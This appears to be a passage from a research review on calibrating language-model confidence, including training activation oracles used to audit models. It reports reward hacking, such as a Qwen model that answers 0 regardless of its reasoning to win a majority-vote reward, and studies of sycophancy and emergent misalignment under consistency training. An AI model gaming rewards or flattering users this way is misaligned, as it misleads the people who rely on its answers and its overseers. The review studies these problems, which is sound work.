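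The judge in this study could compare each reconstruction with the original text, so grading was much easier than it would be for an open question about a model's internal state. The same reward would not help with the secret-word task, because the original text doesn't contain the word. The reward trains a model to recover the target's input text, but an auditor often wants information that the target does not disclose.

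One could also estimate confidence without labels by measuring how well a description lets the second model rebuild the activation, but the evidence for this is weak. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported claims even became more common as reconstruction improved. In four published models of this kind, the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. A good reconstruction therefore shows that a description belongs to the right activation, but is little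 evidence that its details are true.

Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly simply by training an oracle with RLCR's reward on one set of planted secrets, then comparing its stated confidence with the agreement of 20 samples on a different set. The rescaling results show why the test secrets should be new.

### Comparisons on ordinary language models

When ordinary models haven't been trained to express uncertainty, their written confidence is also a poor guide to whether their answers are correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared written confidence with answer probability, rescaled using labelled cases. Across the models tested, the written confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60. The rescaled probability had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75.

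The written numbers look far better calibrated here than on the oracles, where the ECE was 0.56 to 0.78. This may be because the models were right more often. A model that states 95% for every answer has an ECE of 0.20 if it is right 75% of the time and 0.73 if it is right 22% of the time, although in both cases the number does nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC does not depend on overall accuracy in this way, and its values here are much closer to those on the oracles.

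*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) adds a trained predictor to the comparison. The model tested, Gemma 3 4B, answered 57.2% of the test questions correctly and stated the highest possible confidence for 97.7% of them. Its written confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. The spread of its probability over possible tokens, measured in a single pass, had an AUROC of 0.701. A probe trained on labelled cases reached 0.805 using activations from the last layer and 0.837 using those from a middle layer.

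The study also reports a near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but this score apparently counts how many of the ten are right, which requires the answer key. A user without the key can see only whether the samples agree, so the score does not show that agreement beats the probe. On a set of 2,000 questions, the model was right in all ten samples for 48.2% of the questions and in none for 36.5%, and these two groups are easy to separate with the key.

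Tan and colleagues' work on repeated errors is a fairer comparison, and its probes detected many errors that semantic entropy missed. But those probes were trained on data from the same dataset as the test questions, and the separate predictor that Lee and Lee tested on Qwen2.5-7B became almost useless on unfamiliar questions. Measuring agreement between sampled answers doesn't depend on a training set, so it should avoid this particular problem.

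*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that which method did better depended on the measure. The study gave GPT-4.1 mini 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and compared two methods, agreement and the average of ten written ratings. Agreement had the higher rank correlation with correctness (0.31 against 0.21). The written ratings did better on AURC, the average error rate among the kept answers as the user keeps fewer and fewer of them (0.30 against 0.44, where lower is better). With only 50 questions, both differences could be due to chance.

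The written ratings also took ten generations per question, so they lost the usual advantage of stated confidence, which is that it takes little compute. On AIME maths problems, the software could read a rating from the model's replies to only three of 50 questions. An oracle that needs to report its confidence through an automatic system would first have to learn to follow the format reliably.

Repeated sampling can do little to improve the answers of a very accurate model. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three reasoning models solved an average of 93.5% of a set of maths problems with one sample and 94.0% with eight. Whether the other seven samples justify the extra computation therefore depends almost entirely on how much they improve the confidence estimates.

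### Why the rankings differ

Which method is better calibrated can depend on the temperature. On Qwen3.6-27B, answer probability has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.131, while agreement has an ECE of 0.147 at T = 1 and 0.125 at T = 1.3. A difference found at only one temperature may therefore not hold at others.

Using labels to rescale confidences removes much of the difference in ECE between methods. Comparing raw confidences favours methods that happen to be on the right scale, such as agreement on Qwen3-8B, while comparing rescaled confidences mainly favours methods that rank the answers correctly. It is unfair to compare one method's rescaled confidences with another's raw ones, unless the user would also have labels for only one of them.

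The answer format matters just as much. Candidate scoring is better than agreement partly because it is given the 20 possible answers. Label scoring is better than a written number, although both use the same question. A result such as "stated confidence does not work" may therefore apply only to one way of measuring the model's confidence.

Even with the same answers and confidences, the choice of measure can decide the winner. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. Two methods rank the answers from most to least confident, with R for right and W for wrong:

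| | Order of the answers | AUROC | AURC | Right among the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | W R R R R R W W W W | 0.80 | 0.41 | 2 of 3 |
| Method 2 | R R R W W R W R W W | 0.80 | 0.27 | 3 of 3 |

Both methods rank a right answer above a wrong one in 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so their AUROC is the same. Method 1 ranks a wrong answer first, and that error counts at every level of coverage, which raises its AURC. Agreement is vulnerable to this pattern because an error that the model repeats in every sample goes to the top of the ranking. An auditor who can follow up only a few answers should therefore compare methods by how many of their most confident answers are right, even if their AUROC is equal.

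## Training a model to report its own agreement rate

Consensus sampling requires extra computation for every question a user asks. A developer can move most of that computation into training by sampling many answers to each training question, measuring how well they agree, and teaching the model to state the level of agreement next to a single answer. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) describes an early version of this method. The developer first samples repeatedly and merges answers that mean the same thing, then uses a separate set of questions to convert each answer's share of the samples into a realistic probability, and finally fine-tunes the model to write a confidence label with its answer, as in "Berlin is the capital of Germany [high confidence]".

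An agreement rate is a more detailed training target than the grade of a single answer. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, the Brier reward used in RLCR compares its stated confidence with one right or wrong answer at a time, so the 70% appears only as an average over many graded answers. The agreement rate among twenty samples can give a figure near 70% for that question at once, if agreement roughly matches accuracy.

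### From samples to a stated figure

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, applied this idea to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. They began by sampling several answers to each training question at temperature 1. Software turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and recorded the similarity of every pair of answers in a matrix. The matrix is scaled so that its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … add up to 1, and the uncertainty score is

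H = −Σ λᵢ · ln λᵢ

If all the answers have the same vector, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and H is 0. If ten answers have nothing in common, each eigenvalue is 0.1 and H is 2.30. H allows for partial similarity, whereas semantic entropy puts two answers either in the same group or in different ones. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an H of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for two unrelated answers. "1998" and "1 October 1998" could count as nearly the same.

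Jenane and colleagues then used Platt scaling to convert each score into a probability that the answer is wrong. To get the labels for this step, they had the model answer a separate set of questions at a temperature of 0.1 and used GPT-4o-mini to compare these answers with the reference answers.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model received a question and an answer it had already written, wrote one or two sentences about why the answer might be right or wrong, and stated its uncertainty u as a number from 0 to 1. With u* as the target from the previous step, the reward was

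R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − u*|)

For a target of 0.30, stating 0.60 earns a reward of 0.70, and stating anything between 0.25 and 0.35 earns the maximum of 0.95. The target for each question is a fixed number, so the model earns the most by stating that number. Absolute error would be a bad choice for training directly on whether answers are right or wrong. If an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected absolute error is smallest when the model states an uncertainty of 0, so training would push it towards extreme values.

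This training can't damage the answers because it changes only a small set of added weights, which the software can switch on after the model has written its answer. However, each question now takes two generations, one for the answer and one for the report.

Jenane and colleagues used 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and training took between 10 and 14 hours on one H200 processor. For comparison, they trained a second version on the same questions with a Brier reward, which also changed only the report. The table shows the results on 2,000 new questions from the same two sources and on GSM8K, which was not part of the training:

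| | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number only | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with written reflection | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The entropy target gave much better calibration, while the Brier reward was slightly better at ranking the answers. On familiar questions, the ECE comparison is somewhat unfair to the Brier version, because Platt scaling had already put the entropy targets on the right scale, and a user with the same labels could have rescaled the Brier version's reports after training. The GSM8K result is more impressive, because neither version had any labels from maths problems. But it comes from one model and one unfamiliar dataset, and an AUROC of 0.667 means the model's report is only moderately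 useful for picking out right answers.

The trained report also only partly matches the order of its targets, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. Jenane and colleagues do not give the AUROC of the sampled entropy, so it is unclear how much a user loses by relying on the report instead of sampling.

### Which labels the method needs

The Brier reward needs a grade for every answer used in training, while the entropy reward needs grades only to fit the Platt curve's two parameters. Reinforcement learning with the entropy reward can therefore use questions with no known answer.

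This could be an advantage for activation oracles, since open questions about activations rarely have known answers. An auditor could fit the curve on cases with planted secrets, then train the report on questions like those in real audits. This would work only if the curve also held for those questions, which the auditor could not check. It may not hold, since Torrielli and colleagues' rescaling worked much less well on new secret words than on familiar ones.

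The targets also have to vary enough to teach the model anything. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten samples were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Unlike agreement or entropy, these targets require an answer key. As preregistered, the study trained only on the 1,107 of 2,000 questions where the most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining targets were 95%, and the model learned to write 95% almost every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

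A second, unplanned attempt used all 2,000 questions and reached an AUROC of 0.774. The model now gave only two confidence values, 95% and 5%, almost equally often. Answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Both values were therefore about 18 points too extreme, though a user with some labels could easily correct this. A control version trained on shuffled targets had an AUROC of 0.501, so the targets mattered, not just the practice in writing a number.

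Accuracy fell by about 7.5 percentage points in both attempts. Training on wrong answers can't be the main reason, because the first attempt included only questions whose most common answer was right. The fine-tuning trained the model on the answer as well as the confidence, which Jenane and colleagues avoided doing.

Agreement targets can also lack variety because a chat model gives the same answer every time it is sampled. Some models in Liu's *The Alignment Tax* did this on many questions. A model that did it on most questions would have nearly the same target for all of them.

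### What the report inherits

A model trained to report its agreement rate also learns to be confident in the errors it repeats. Suppose that 85% of the answers on which all samples agree are right. Platt scaling then gives each of these answers a target of about 85%, including the false ones. The reported confidence can be well calibrated on average and still not distinguish the false answers from the true ones. A reward based on whether answers are right can teach the model to distinguish some of them, which may be why the Brier version ranked answers slightly better.

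Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 TriviaQA questions and compared each answer with three more samples. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and in two of the other's eight.

In this test, copying the agreement rate would have made the models' stated confidence worse. Without any training, their stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. The activation oracles' written numbers, by contrast, were useless. These AUROCs are uncertain because the models made few errors, and three samples give only a coarse agreement rate. Even so, a developer should compare the two signals on a model before training it to report its agreement rate.

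A model's stated confidence can also depend on how the prompt asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, the stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. With a threshold of 0.8, these changes reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer.

### Rewarding agreement together with correctness

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, object to stated confidence partly because they found that a Llama model trained with RLCR gave different confidences to responses with the same answer. They instead leave out the stated confidence and train the model so that its right answers agree with each other and its wrong ones don't.

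For each question, the model writes eight answers. If s is the share of the other seven that agree with an answer, the reward is

1 + λ · s for a right answer

λ · (1 − s) for a wrong answer

where λ is the weight given to agreement. Suppose that λ is 1, five answers are right and the other three give the same wrong answer. Each right answer agrees with four of the other seven and earns 1.57. Each wrong one agrees with two and earns 0.71, but would have earned 1 if the three wrong answers had all been different. The reward therefore discourages the model from repeating an error, which an ordinary reward for correctness does not do.

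On HotpotQA, this lowered the Llama model's ECE from 0.295 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.913. Training for correctness alone gave an ECE of 0.257 and an AUROC of 0.809. The average AUROC over four sets of questions was between 0.80 and 0.87 for the three models tested, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for RLCR. The comparison is not entirely fair, because RLCR's training prompts included paragraphs to consult and the test prompts did not.

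Training also raised the Llama model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 18.8% to 27.0%, but training for correctness alone raised it to 30.8%. The weight λ may explain part of this difference. It rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, so in the second half, among answers that no other sample shares, a wrong one gets a higher reward than a right one. For example, if one of eight answers is right and the seven wrong ones all differ, at λ = 1.2 the right answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets 1.2. On very hard questions, training then pushes the model away from its only right answer. The problem was much worse when Yu and colleagues used only the agreement part of the reward, and accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training questions.

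This method needs a known answer to each of its 10,000 training questions, and the user still has to sample, though it may take fewer samples. On HotpotQA, the trained Llama model had an AUROC of at least 0.90 with eight samples, while the untrained one reached 0.74 with 32. For an activation oracle, the method could therefore improve consensus sampling, if the benefit carries over from planted secrets to real audits.

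### What happens when agreement is the whole reward

Other methods reward agreement without an answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, and every answer that matches the majority earns a reward. The aim is to improve accuracy, since the majority is often right, but the reward also reinforces the majority answer when it is wrong.

If a model gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer wins a majority vote among eleven samples 75% of the time. If training that rewards matching the vote raises the wrong answer's share to 70%, it wins 92% of the time, and further training raises its share again. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

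Agreement then loses its value as a measure of confidence, because the agreement rate is near 100% on every question. Accuracy may stay the same or improve, so a developer who looks only at accuracy could miss the problem. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that the majority answer's share rose faster under this reward than under training with the right answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

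A model can also earn the reward without solving the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that learned to end its solutions to science problems with the answer 0. On a problem about dissolving sugar, its reasoning reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams, but its final answer was still 0. All its samples agreed, so it received the full reward.

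Adding randomness does not solve this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that methods that keep the answers varied but treat them all alike preserve the order of their probabilities. These methods can keep the right answer among the samples, but they can't move it ahead of a wrong answer that was more probable at the start.

Majority rewards sometimes work almost as well as a real answer key, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when. Its explanation depends on whether the errors in the votes across a whole batch of problems have a common component. If wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, they may largely cancel out, while the right votes reinforce each other. The method could therefore improve accuracy, but it doesn't make the agreement rate informative again on problems where the majority is wrong.

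When a model is trained to report its agreement rate, the reward must not change its answers. Otherwise, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to give the same answer in every sample and state a confidence of 100%, which would always match the agreement rate. Jenane and colleagues prevent this by taking the target agreement rates from the original model and training only the report.

### The case for consistency training

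In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) call for optimising language models for self-consistency, and argue that developers should use this kind of training much more widely. Three of them also developed RLCR. Their main argument is that many faults can't be seen in a single answer. For example, a model that agrees with whatever the user believes may give a reasonable answer each time, and the fault appears only when someone compares its answers to two users with opposite views. Ordinary training grades each answer separately, so it can't target inconsistencies between answers.

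Pres and colleagues propose adding a score for consistency across groups of related inputs. They expect this to be practical because checking whether two answers are consistent is usually easier than writing a correct one, and current models can do much of the checking. The same approach could train a model to describe its own behaviour accurately. They think such a model would be easier to audit, and that this could be worth some loss of accuracy.

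Pres and colleagues include calibration among their examples. The model states the probability that it will answer a question correctly, and a proper scoring rule compares this with the share of correct answers among several samples. They point out that this example, unlike the earlier ones, needs an external source of truth. Their proposal therefore doesn't support training a model's confidence on agreement alone.

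They also acknowledge that a model could become consistent by giving cautious answers that never contradict each other. To prevent this, they propose combining the consistency score with ordinary training, or limiting how far the model may move from its starting point. They still consider it an open question whether consistency training makes models too rigid for some tasks.

Two months earlier, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) had provided evidence that such training can be harmful. Africa and Mani trained models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, in 602 runs. Five of the methods train a model on its own outputs, usually after selecting or revising them. These five reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general, in 72% of runs.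 They reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a test or reward, in 63%. But they reduced sycophancy in only 25% and usually made it worse.

Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable the behaviour is. Reward hacking took many forms, while sycophantic answers followed much the same pattern of approval and praise. Training for consistency reinforces behaviour that is already consistent. A control experiment partly supports this. Training on a single output per prompt, with no selection, left sycophancy almost unchanged, while two of the methods that select or revise outputs raised it by 4.2 and 7.8 percentage points.

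The starting model also made a large difference. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in base models but hardly changed in chat models. Earlier studies had found that consistency training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models in those studies, which usually gave honest answers when the prompt contained no hint of the user's opinion, so copying those answers to other prompts spread the honest behaviour. The two papers are compatible, since consistency training spreads whatever the model already does most reliably.

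Activation oracles may have similar habits. For example, Qwen-based oracles tended to answer "No" in Bauer and colleagues' test for sycophancy. Training them to be consistent could make that answer even more frequent, and the agreement rate they report would then give it high confidence.

### When the training pays for itself

A trained report saves generations on every question, so the benefit depends on how many questions users ask. If training costs as much as C generations, sampling takes k generations per question and the trained model takes m, training is cheaper after

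C/(k − m) questions

As an illustration, suppose that training costs as much as 2 million generations, sampling takes 20 per question, and the trained model takes one. Each question then saves 19 generations, and training pays for itself after about 105,000 questions. These are invented round figures, not measurements. The table shows how the result changes if users need fewer samples, or if the model writes its report in a separate generation, as in Jenane and colleagues' method:

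| Samples replaced | Report with the answer | Report in a second generation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 105,000 questions | 111,000 questions |
| 10 | 222,000 questions | 250,000 questions |
| 5 | 500,000 questions | 667,000 questions |

The method of Jenane and colleagues might take less compute. They don't report the number of samples per question, but 20 samples for each of 18,000 questions would be 360,000 generations. Their reinforcement learning ran for 1,000 steps, which would add 512,000 generations with 32 questions per step and 16 reports per question. The total of 872,000 would break even at about 48,000 questions, not counting the compute for updating the weights. A second generation that contains only a short report also takes less compute than a full answer.

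The break-even count starts again whenever the developer retrains the model, because the old training targets are out of date. An oracle that took 2 million generations to build would never save that many if it answered only 30,000 questions between retrainings. The count also starts again when an auditor moves to a new target model and needs a new oracle, as is usually the case.

For a single audit, sampling therefore takes far fewer generations. In the same illustration, 5,000 questions take 100,000 generations with sampling and just over 2 million with training. A monitoring system that asks an oracle 100,000 questions a day would save enough generations to make up for the training in little more than a day. Even then, the developer should first try rescaled answer probability, which also takes one generation per question and did about as well as agreement on most of Torrielli and colleagues'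 oracles. A trained report would have to be better than both to justify the training.
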